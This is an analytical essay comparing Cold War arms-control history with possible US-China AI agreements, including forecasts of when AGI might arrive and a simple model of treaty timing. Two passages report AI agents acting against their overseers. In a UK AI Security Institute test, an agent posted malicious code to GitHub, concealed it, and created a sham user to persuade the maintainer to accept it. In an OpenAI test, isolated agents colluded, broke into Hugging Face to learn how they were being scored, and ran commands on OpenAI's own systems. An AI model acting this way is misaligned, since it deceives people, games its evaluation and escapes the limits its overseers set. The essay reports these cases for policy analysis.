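The agreement spread, and twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed incident-prevention agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. All of these agreements regulated behaviour without limiting how many ships either side could build.

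### What wider studies measure

A larger sample might show whether CBMs generally work. *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, lists 303 measures among 125 pairs of rival states: 187 bilateral treaties, 61 multilateral treaties and 55 international organisations. It records which measures were active for each pair in each year from 1945 to 2006, for a total of 5,959 observations.

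They then scored every measure from one to five. A single exchange of information scores one, a single promise to limit behaviour scores two, and repeated exchanges of information score three. Repeated limits with verification score four, and joint defence or foreign policy scores five. The Incidents at Sea Agreement scores three, and NATO scores five.

These scores measure how effective each agreement should be, judging by its text, not whether incidents or wars became rarer. The definition also includes verified arms limits, so anyone testing whether small steps lead to such limits would first have to separate the two. The researchers mostly did not record when states abandoned a measure, because they expected this to be uncommon.

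Bernauer and colleagues' ranking does challenge the practitioners. They assume that a measure builds more confidence when it requires a state to sacrifice more, since a government with hostile plans would be less willing to do so. If they are right, small steps are less convincing because they require little sacrifice, which is also why they are easy to agree on.

*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* comes closer to testing outcomes. It compares 22 successful and unsuccessful cases since the end of the First World War, looking at great-power rivalry, national limits, demilitarisation and delegation. It does not test whether adopting CBMs beforehand made a difference, so individual cases are still the best evidence on sequence.

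### Cases that break the pattern

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits without a series of smaller agreements before it. When the conference opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, startled the other delegates by naming the battleships that each navy should scrap. Less than three months later, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that capped the total tonnage of their capital ships, the largest warships.

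Inspectors weren't needed because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, detection was likely and cheating was slow. Britain's Admiralty thought it would soon hear about any new battleship or submarine. Small excesses in tonnage were harder to detect, but the British did not think they mattered much.

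The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that built airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. Inspections might have helped, but the British feared that inspectors would discover how small their stocks of war material had become. The naval limits held until the mid-1930s, while countries kept building other weapons.

The 1922 naval treaty gives advocates of an AI treaty some encouragement, since very large data centres, like battleships, are big, expensive and slow to build. Research on algorithms is more like the aircraft industry, because civilian and military work look much the same. The 1922 powers had also recently fought on the same side and all wanted to save money after a ruinous war, advantages that Washington and Beijing lack.

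The ban on biological weapons came before any confidence-building measures for them. President Nixon renounced the American offensive programme in 1969, and states began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, before the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The confidence-building measures later added to the convention didn't lead to verification. Negotiators spent years in the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections, and the United States rejected it in 2001.

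By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a ban that nobody could monitor should not have been possible. It was possible because the United States had already decided it could do without these weapons, so it gave up little by signing. The Soviet Union signed and cheated. Countries can therefore reach a treaty quickly without taking small steps first, but it can still fail, and adding weak reporting later won't necessarily fix it.

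India and Pakistan are the hardest case for the view that small steps lead to large treaties. Their senior military commanders have had a hotline since the war of 1971. In 1988 the two governments promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January. They agreed in 1991 to give notice of large military exercises and in 2005 to give notice of ballistic missile tests. In 1992 they jointly renounced chemical weapons, though India disclosed a stockpile five years later. They have never agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, and both have built more.

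India and Pakistan also fought in 1999 and again in 2025. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during the 2025 war. Yet commanders used the hotline to arrange the ceasefire. Decades of CBMs gave the two countries a way to stop fighting, which was very valuable, but did not bring them closer to nuclear limits. One reason is that India also arms against China, so a deal with Pakistan alone would not settle how many weapons India wants. The United States and China have a simpler problem in AI as long as they remain well ahead of everyone else.

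These cases show that states can agree to limits without taking small steps, and that even many small steps don't always lead to limits. The cases don't rule out that small steps improve the odds of a treaty.

### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, combined weapons limits with routines developed under earlier agreements. It allowed the United States and Russia up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged data, inspected each other's bases and sent an average of five or six notifications a day, according to the Russian International Affairs Council.

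The exchange of information under New START failed before the limits on weapons did. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. The Russian International Affairs Council says the final trigger was the duty to report where Russian bombers were while Ukraine was striking their bases, apparently with help from American intelligence. Those reports had reassured both sides in peacetime, but during the war Moscow saw them as a threat to its aircraft.

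Both countries nevertheless stayed close to the limits for another three years. American officials did not find that Russia had exceeded them on a large scale, although they thought it might have gone over the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that authoritarian states hostile to the West typically violate limits that become inconvenient. Russia's behaviour only partly fits this claim, because it abandoned the checks but largely kept to the limits.

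New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a binding cap on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia had offered in September 2025 to observe the central limits for another year without verification. President Trump called the offer a good idea but apparently never answered it. On the day the treaty expired, he asked for a new and better one, but there were no active negotiations on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). Kimball wrote in September that the Trump administration had still not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

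Some of the older and simpler measures have lasted longer, including the hotline, which still exists. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the 1973 agreement to consult urgently when there is a risk of nuclear war as still in force. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Measures that are separate from a treaty can outlast it, which is a reason not to put every AI hotline and notification requirement inside a comprehensive treaty.

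The remaining measures don't replace what ended. Both countries can put stored warheads back on their missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a maximum effort could nearly double both arsenals, though it considers this highly unlikely. Neither government can learn from launch notices how many warheads the other has on missiles in its silos.

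## Is there time for a step-by-step approach?

Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, about 18 years after the first atomic explosion. SALT I, which capped long-range nuclear forces, came nearly nine years after the hotline, and START I, which cut those forces, came 28 years after it. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. At the Cold War's pace, they would accept their first caps on AI in 2035 and their first cuts in 2054.

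However, these intervals exaggerate how long the diplomacy itself has to take. For much of the 28 years before START I, at least one government did not want such a treaty or could not have checked compliance with it.

### Years of preparation and days at the table

The time from a first proposal or first talks to a signature is a better guide to the speed of negotiation:

| Agreement | Starting point | Signed | Time taken |
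|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Conference, November 1921 | February 1922 | Under 3 months |
| Hotline memorandum | US proposal, December 1962 | June 1963 | 6 months |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Talks, 1958 | August 1963 | Nearly 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Talks, 1965 | July 1968 | About 3 years |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | US proposal, 1968 | May 1972 | About 4 years |
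| SALT I | Talks, November 1969 | May 1972 | 2½ years |
| INF Treaty | Talks, 1980 | December 1987 | About 7 years, with a break |

Small agreements were not consistently faster to reach than large ones. The Incidents at Sea Agreement took longer from proposal to signature than SALT I took from first session to signature, mainly because Moscow waited two years before agreeing to talk. Both governments agreed to the hotline quickly because they had just been through the Cuban missile crisis.

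The final talks on the Limited Test Ban Treaty took less than two weeks, after nearly five years of argument about inspections. Governments that opened AI talks today could work from MIRI's draft, but they have not spent years learning what the other side will refuse.

A signed treaty may not take effect immediately. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, nearly two years after it was first signed, because enough countries had to ratify it first. An AI treaty open to every country could face a similar wait, though the United States and China could start applying its terms to each other sooner.

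AI negotiators would also be trying to limit something that changes during the talks. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Finke cites, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12. At that pace, a company could build two gigawatt-scale sites in succession in the time it took to negotiate SALT I.

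Better algorithms would cause a similar problem by weakening a compute threshold before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the threshold, but each reduction would be another thing to argue about.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because people use the term for different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which could do the mental work that most people typically do, from full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026, according to Digg, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028. His forecasts suggest full AGI would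 arrive in the first half of the 2030s.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, defines AGI just as strictly but expects it sooner. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in October he gave a range of two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five.

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He told an audience in Toronto in November that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). In an interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

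Other researchers expect a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil still gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

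Recent experience is some reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have predicted well.

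If the same correction held for longer forecasts, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine. This extrapolation is crude, because forecasting the next 18 months of progress is different from forecasting when AGI will arrive. Still, nine years would leave time for a negotiation as long as the INF Treaty's.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The shortest forecasts depend on AI taking over much of the work of improving AI. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

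The next month the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark and the report may both be accurate. The News International explains the phrase as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, and AI could do a great deal of that without shortening the whole process much. A remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than a formal assessment, although Google was assessing its own work.

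The finding is evidence against forecasts like Christiano's, which assume a sudden acceleration. It is weaker evidence against Hassabis's forecast, because AI has been improving quickly without one. He gave his two-to-three-year range in the same month that his company reported no significant speed-up.

### How much better would small steps have to work?

A simple calculation with invented figures can illustrate the effect of a delay, though it is not a forecast. Suppose governments could negotiate a treaty directly in two years, slightly faster than SALT I. If they took small steps first, they would finish in five years, about as long as states needed to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and bring it into force. Suppose also that a treaty helps only if it takes effect before AGI arrives.

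If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and its median arrival is m years away, the probability that it has not arrived by year t is

P(t) = 2^(−t/m)

When t equals m, this comes to one half, as it should for a median. Let D be the chance that a direct attempt produces a treaty, and S the chance that small steps eventually produce one, leaving AGI aside in both cases. Small steps are the better bet if

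S × 2^(−5/m) > D × 2^(−2/m)

which simplifies to S/D > 2^(3/m). The steps therefore have to be 2^(3/m) times as likely to succeed:

| Median arrival of AGI (m) | No AGI by year 2 | No AGI by year 5 | How many times as likely small steps must be to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 44% | 13% | 3.4 |
| 3 years | 63% | 31% | 2 |
| 8 years | 84% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 15 years | 91% | 79% | 1.15 |

Christiano's one-in-three chance would imply a median of 1.7 years if it applied every year, though he was talking about superintelligence. Hassabis's range ends at three years, and Legg's range for full AGI ends at roughly eight. Erdil's median for full automation is close to fifteen years.

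If a direct attempt has a 10% chance of success, then with a three-year median, small steps need a 20% chance to match it, and with a 15-year median, 11.5%. For someone who gives the two medians equal weight, small steps need to be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as a direct attempt.

The choice depends on the chances of success for small steps (S) and a direct attempt (D), as well as on timelines. An incrementalist might give a direct attempt a 1% chance and small steps 10%. That person should still choose small steps if the median timeline is three years, and would have reason to switch only if it were less than about 11 months. A treaty advocate who thinks small steps barely improve the odds should attempt a treaty directly even if the median timeline is 15 years. The Cold War record is compatible with small steps improving the odds, but it doesn't show that they double them.

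Assuming a constant yearly chance can mislead. If AGI were certain to arrive between year two and year five, a treaty that took two years would always be in time and one that took five never would, however promising the small steps looked. Erdil's forecast doesn't fit the formula well either. Under the formula, a median of 2040 implies about a 10% chance before 2029, which is half the chance he gives to the rapid self-improvement he discussed with Kokotajlo. The two events are not identical, but his forecast suggests that the risk in the next few years may be higher than a distant median implies.

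A treaty that came after AGI could still help, because governments might still be able to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would rather not rely on that, and want to halt development before AI can automate AI research. AI could reach that point before AGI, which would leave less time than the table suggests.

If ratification added a year to both routes, each would be less likely to finish in time, but the required ratio would stay the same because the gap between them would still be three years.

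### Taking the steps at the same time

The five years in the example could consist of one year to set up a hotline and regular talks, two to develop verification, and two to negotiate limits. If governments started all three together, they could finish in two years, and small steps would no longer delay a treaty. Those steps would be worth including as long as they did not make a treaty less likely.

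If verification took three years instead, it would delay the rest. The combined effort would then have to be 2^(1/m) times as likely to succeed as a two-year direct attempt, or 1.26 times for a three-year median and 1.05 for a 15-year median. That requirement is much easier to meet than the one for steps taken in sequence.

The SALT talks, which produced the two small agreements of 1971 along the way, worked partly like this, as would MIRI's staged scenario.

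Some of this work can't be done in parallel. Negotiators can't settle the details of an inspection until engineers know what inspectors can measure, and the same few officials may have to staff every meeting. Political demands can also cause delays, as they did when Moscow tied better communications to a disarmament treaty. Governments could avoid this by keeping the talks separate, so that a dispute over training limits would not delay an incident channel.

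Preparatory work requires neither government to agree to a limit in advance, and it could shorten a negotiation whenever one begins.

### Short timelines as an argument for small steps

Incrementalists can argue that short timelines favor their approach. If AGI is two or three years away, governments may not have time to finish a comprehensive treaty, so they should agree on whatever they can now. With a median forecast of three years until AGI, a hotline that took six months to arrange, as the one in 1963 did, would have an 89% chance of being in place before AGI. A treaty that took two years would have a 63% chance, if governments managed to agree on one.

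Suppose governments were certain to agree on the hotline within six months, while a two-year attempt at a treaty had a 10% chance of success. By the same method, with a 15-year median, the treaty would have to be worth about 11 times as much as the hotline to justify choosing it. That rises to about 14 times with a three-year median and about 18 times with Christiano's 1.7 years. Short timelines favour the hotline, but the treaty's low chance of success matters more.

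Treaty advocates can accept these figures and still prefer the treaty, because they expect a hotline to do very little about loss of control. A hotline's value depends on what has gone wrong. Field recounts an example Christiano gave in Toronto, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub and tried to hide what it had done. It then created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept the code. If something similar happened to another country's power grid, a hotline could be very useful, because people could still investigate and respond.

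Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a much worse outcome, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and even President Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A hotline would let one government tell another that this was happening, but by then neither could do much about it.

Short timelines can also be a reason for limits that don't need a treaty. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being developed, and the American companies would find it much harder to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. A company could begin such a pause on its own, though it would worry about competitors that carried on.

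Hassabis draws a more cautious conclusion from a short timeline. He would wait to write rules until people understand the technology better, and Kanchwala quotes him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". A rushed treaty could put its limits in the wrong place. But if his forecast is right, governments that waited even two years would have at most about a year left to negotiate.

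Erdil and Kokotajlo expect very different futures, but both told Patel that if the world is likely to need a treaty on superintelligence, the United States should stop antagonising China, which it could do immediately.

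## Do small steps build towards limits or take their place?

Governments can set up a hotline while they negotiate a treaty, so small steps need not delay one, but they might make one less likely. Incrementalists expect each agreement to help with the next, because officials gain practice and both governments see that a deal can hold. Critics of partial measures expect worried citizens to relax once governments have signed something. They also expect the competition to continue in whatever the agreement still allows, with a kind of official approval.

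Small steps could both build towards limits and take their place, so it matters which effect is larger. Two treaties allow a rough test. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal, and SALT I, in 1972, capped missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile. Both treaties set limits, so they are evidence about partial measures in general and only indirectly about CBMs. A hotline is less likely than a test ban to end public protests, but it also leaves more of the arms competition unrestricted.

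### Nuclear tests after 1963

The table compares American and Soviet nuclear tests in the ten years to the end of 1963 with those in the next ten. The totals are sums of yearly counts by SIPRI, the Swedish peace research institute, as given in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*.

| Tests | 1954–63 | 1964–73 |
|---|---|---|
| American, in the air or under water | 173 | 0 |
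| American, underground | 131 | 389 |
| Soviet, in the air or under water | 211 | 0 |
| Soviet, underground | 2 | 174 |
| Total | 517 | 563 |

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped the kinds of test that the treaty banned, but the total number of tests rose by 9%. American tests increased by 28% and Soviet tests fell by 18%.

Critics have described a much bigger increase. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to British prime minister Harold Macmillan, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1989 that the annual rate on both sides became "far greater" after the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* shows a smaller increase. The American average rose from 18 tests a year up to 1963 to 24 a year afterwards, and the Soviet average from 15 to 18. A moratorium of almost three years lowered the earlier averages. Together, the two countries carried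 out 175 tests in 1962, the busiest year, and never more than 73 in a year after the treaty.

The United States had also begun to move its tests underground before it signed. In 1962, 57 of its 96 tests were underground, while the Soviet Union had carried out only two in its history. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, used this to argue for the treaty, telling senators that it would slow Soviet progress and "prolong the duration of our technological superiority".

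The critics have better evidence in what President Kennedy promised to get the treaty through the Senate. The journalist I. F. Stone wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1970 that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, would accept the treaty only with safeguards, including "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told senators that the military budget would probably go up as a result. McNamara also confirmed a plan to expand from about 500 missiles to more than 1,700 by 1966. But the Kennedy administration had set that goal in 1961, so the treaty neither caused nor limited the expansion.

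Public pressure did fade. The campaign against testing had been driven by fear of fallout, especially the radioactive strontium found in milk. When the tests in the air stopped, Stone wrote, support for further disarmament "evaporated rapidly". One reason is that the treaty had solved the problem that frightened most people. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) cite a tentative American estimate that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths. They call the treaty a public health success, though one that made underground tests routine. Something similar could happen with AI. Many voters worry most about harms they can see, such as what chatbots do to children, and an agreement that dealt with those might leave few people demanding limits on superintelligence.

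It took another 33 years to agree on a full test ban. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. From 1977 to 1980 President Carter sought a full ban but failed. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* links his failure to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, whereas Zuckerman blamed officials in the American and British delegations who did not want a ban. Governments signed a full ban in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and Washington and Moscow had stopped testing. It is still not in force because nine states that must ratify it have not done so.

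Whether the partial treaty caused the wait depends on what governments could have agreed to instead. Macmillan's government had wanted a full ban, and an article published by the United Nations describes the partial one as "the failure of larger hopes". Khrushchev would accept three inspections a year and Kennedy wanted seven, so on paper they were not far apart. But Zuckerman came to believe the number hardly mattered, because American weapons designers and military chiefs opposed any treaty that stopped them developing new warheads. If he was right, the alternative to the partial treaty in 1963 was no treaty and more fallout.

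### Warheads after SALT I

SALT I froze land-based missile silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and capped submarine launch tubes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads. Both countries could therefore fit each missile with several warheads (MIRVs) that flew to separate targets.

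The Pentagon published these estimates of long-range warheads:

| Date | United States | Soviet Union | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 | 8,200 |
| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 | 11,000 |
| January 1978 | 9,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 16,000 |

The total nearly doubled in eight and a half years while the limits on launchers stayed in place. These figures are probably low, because the Pentagon left out many bomber weapons, partly to avoid revealing its war plans (Norris and Cochran, 1997, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*). An earlier paper, *Making A Virtue of Necessity* (Norris and Cochran, 1990), puts the growth between 1972 and 1990 at more than 13,000 warheads.

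This growth began before SALT I. The American total rose by 1,700 in the 18 months before mid-1972, or about 1,100 a year, and by about 900 a year over the next three years. The agreement allowed a programme already under way to continue, much as the test ban had done.

The gap still made the balance more dangerous. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and one accurate warhead can destroy one silo. If every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker must fire all 100 to destroy the other side's missiles. With three warheads on each missile, the attacker needs only 34 and keeps 66. Both sides then have more reason to strike first and to fear that the other will. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, an official Pentagon history, describes this as a central criticism of the SALT agreements. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the Soviet Union then put multiple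 warheads on its large missiles, and the United States answered with a massive military build-up in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

Incrementalists can point out that later negotiators took up what SALT I had left out. SALT II put moderate limits on MIRVs, and START I limited warheads. Norris and Cochran also credit the SALT treaties with making each side's forces more predictable. But they expected START to return the United States only to about its 1973 number of warheads, and the Soviet Union to about its 1980 number. START's negotiators also left gaps, such as a rule that would count a bomber loaded with 24 bombs and short-range missiles as carrying one warhead.

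On this evidence, partial limits did not prevent stronger ones, but they did little to slow the competition in the decades before those came. The same could happen with a compute threshold for AI as algorithms improve.

### Alva Myrdal's complaint

Alva Myrdal represented Sweden at the disarmament talks in Geneva from 1962 to 1973 and became the best-known critic of partial measures. Her 1976 book, *The Game of Disarmament*, described the arms race as a game that the two superpowers played against everyone else. According to Joseph Kruzel's review of the book, she argued that their half-measures gave an illusion of progress and helped to keep the race going. In Time's *Prizes*, an article about her 1982 Nobel Peace Prize, she called the years of negotiation "a kind of occupational therapy".

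Myrdal supported some small steps. *New Roads to Disarmament* (Myrdal, 1967) called the partial test ban the greatest disarmament success so far and put general disarmament in "the most distant future". She wanted governments to work on four measures in parallel: a non-proliferation treaty, a full test ban, an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons, and a freeze on missiles and missile defences. The superpowers were pushing only the non-proliferation treaty, the only one of the four that required them to give up nothing. A full test ban would have been a fairer first step, because it would have bound countries with and without nuclear weapons alike. Her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence* (Myrdal, 1982), again supported a first step, this time a freeze on all kinds of weapons systems.

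By her standard, a US-China alert channel for AI would look much like the non-proliferation treaty did in 1967. The two leading powers would give up almost nothing by setting it up, and they could present it to everyone else as progress.

Kruzel thought Myrdal's picture was too simple. He argued that a government that fears its rival will arm and negotiate at the same time, so building weapons after signing a partial limit does not prove bad faith. The aims of arms control can also conflict. Keeping weapons so destructive that nobody dares to start a war may make war less likely, but it makes any war that does happen worse. He added that Soviet secrecy restricted what any treaty could achieve, and that Myrdal largely ignored this.

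### General disarmament and the 2017 ban

Her dispute with the superpowers grew out of an older one. After the Second World War, diplomats discussed a nuclear test ban only as part of larger disarmament schemes. In 1959 Khrushchev proposed that all states give up their armed forces within four years, and in 1962 both superpowers presented draft treaties on general and complete disarmament. People who favoured the large schemes argued that partial measures left the causes of war and most of the weapons in place. Those who favoured partial measures replied that linking all the issues would prevent any agreement. The test ban is good evidence for the case for partial measures. Burr and Montford report that the American government at first tied a ban to progress on disarmament in general, that its scientific advisers thought this unworkable, and that it dropped the condition within months.

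A similar argument arose over the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in July 2017. It bans making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. These states and many of their allies preferred to move step by step, by bringing the full test ban into force, ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, and reducing arsenals further as verification improves.

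Supporters of the treaty answered that governments had been promising these steps for decades. In 1967 Myrdal had listed the test ban and the halt in production as tasks for the immediate future, and 50 years later neither was in force. Supporters argued that a ban would at least make the weapons illegitimate, as earlier treaties had done for chemical weapons and landmines. PRIO's *Nuclear Disarmament and The Nobel Peace Prize* (2017) places the campaign behind the treaty in the same tradition as Myrdal's work.

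Defenders of the step-by-step approach replied that a ban without the countries that own the weapons would not remove any warheads. Supporters of the ban might mistake condemning the lack of disarmament for achieving it. Each side accused the other of accepting a substitute. The defenders' point also applies to an AI treaty, because a superintelligence ban signed by 122 countries but not by the United States or China would leave the leading AI companies free to continue. MIRI's draft avoids this by requiring both countries from the start, but that makes the treaty much harder to achieve.

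### Which AI dangers small steps reach

Whether a small step can replace a limit depends partly on the danger. If information is enough to deal with the danger, governments need only a confidence-building measure.

Information helps most when one country might misread another's accident, such as a malfunctioning drone. The United States and China already have channels for explaining such accidents, including a telephone link between their militaries set up in 2008. Ruhl (2024) writes in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that General Mark Milley reportedly used that link in 2020 to reassure his Chinese counterpart when the Chinese army feared an American attack. Such a link works only if somebody answers, and China did not answer during the balloon crisis of 2023.

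In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps extends the point to AGI. She thinks the most dangerous time may be a long period before it arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that a government might strike first if it believed a rival was about to gain the ability to destroy its nuclear forces, even if no AI could do that. CBMs could correct such a belief, provided the government believed what its rival told it.

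Small steps are only part of what AI in nuclear command needs. Kimball thinks requiring a human to decide on any launch is necessary but insufficient. Officers may have little time and tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, and an AI system may have chosen the options in front of them. A president could order a launch because of a mistaken AI warning without breaking any promise of human control. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, which is a confidence-building measure. He also goes well beyond such measures by calling for independent auditors to check those tools and for engineers to build in automatic barriers to escalation.

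Washington and Beijing both face the danger of misuse by third parties. James Fearon, also writing in the RAND collection, thinks AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power safely attack another, and worries more that it could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. The two governments could warn each other about such a group and compare ways of testing models for dangerous knowledge. But if a company has already released a capable model for anyone to download, a warning cannot undo the release. Someone has to restrict it beforehand, and each government can do this without a treaty, at least for its own companies.

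Confidence-building measures do least to reduce the risk of losing control of AI during a race, because they leave the reasons for racing in place. In his chapter, Miles Brundage argues that competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety, and that the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. An August report by the independent evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. According to an OpenAI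 account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July.

The United States and China did not agree on a channel for AI incidents until September. If the channel had existed before OpenAI's test, the American government could have told China that a company would be testing agents with hacking skills between certain dates. China would have learned little of use from this, since OpenAI believed the agents could not reach the outside world. The American government would also have needed to know about the test.

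A notice would have been most useful in the first hours after OpenAI discovered the break-in. It could have said that an American company's AI had entered outside computers without permission, that no government had ordered it, and that the company was trying to contain it. It could also have described what the intrusion looked like to network defenders and named an official to call. It should have left out the method until Hugging Face had fixed the weakness. It should not have said that the danger was over, because OpenAI might not yet have known everything the agents had done. A second message in August could have reported METR's findings on the number of agents and their motive.

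Chinese companies also publish models on Hugging Face. If officials in Beijing had noticed the intrusion, they might have taken it for an American attempt to tamper with those models, and a notice could have stopped them from retaliating. A notice would have mattered even more if the agents had entered a Chinese company's network. But Beijing could not have checked the explanation straight away, and a government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway AI. An outside investigation like METR's would make the explanation easier to believe, though METR's took weeks.

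The notice would not have prevented the break-in, which had already happened. A fuller report might have led Chinese and American developers to check whether their own agents were properly isolated, and that could have prevented the next break-in. OpenAI and its competitors would still have been free to build more capable agents and test them in the same way. California acted more directly in November by suing OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

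A treaty might not have helped either. MIRI's draft would let companies keep using models they had already trained, so it would have had to take effect before OpenAI trained these models.

### How to tell which is happening

Small steps are more likely to be building towards limits if each agreement requires more of the United States and China than the last. The number of meetings between their officials will be little help, because both claims predict plenty of meetings. An alert channel that led within a year or two to notices of large training runs, and then to a shared threshold, would support the incrementalists. If the channel was still the main achievement after several new generations of models, it would look more like the test ban, whose gap stayed open for 33 years.

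The promises each government makes to its own hawks may be an early sign of whether small steps will lead to limits or replace them. In 1963, the safeguards Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs were a better guide to what followed than the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. If an American president won support for an AI agreement by promising faster military development or fewer rules for AI companies, those promises could do more harm than the agreement did good.

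Public pressure is easier to track than it was in the 1960s. Pollsters can ask the same people about limits on AI before and after an agreement. Reporters can check whether lawmakers drop their bills and whether ministers cite the talks as a reason to wait. Critics would also expect more spending on whatever the agreement does not limit. Any increase has to be compared with the earlier trend, as SALT I shows, because training runs are already growing and further growth alone would not show that the agreement had an effect.

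Another incident like the one at Hugging Face may provide the clearest test. Incrementalists would expect officials who had exchanged notices about it to start discussing common rules for testing such agents. If officials repeatedly exchanged prompt, accurate notices but companies didn't change how they run their tests, that would support the critics, even though the channel had worked as intended.

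## What the US-China AI talks have produced

The incrementalist approach has been tested since May 2024, when American and Chinese officials first met to talk about AI. By early December 2026, the talks had produced a shared position on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a promise to set up a channel for AI incidents, and a pledge on military AI that the public knows about mainly from American interviews. None of these limits what either country may build.

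| Date | Occasion | Result | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials' talks, Geneva | Exchange of views | Each government separately |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Humans to keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
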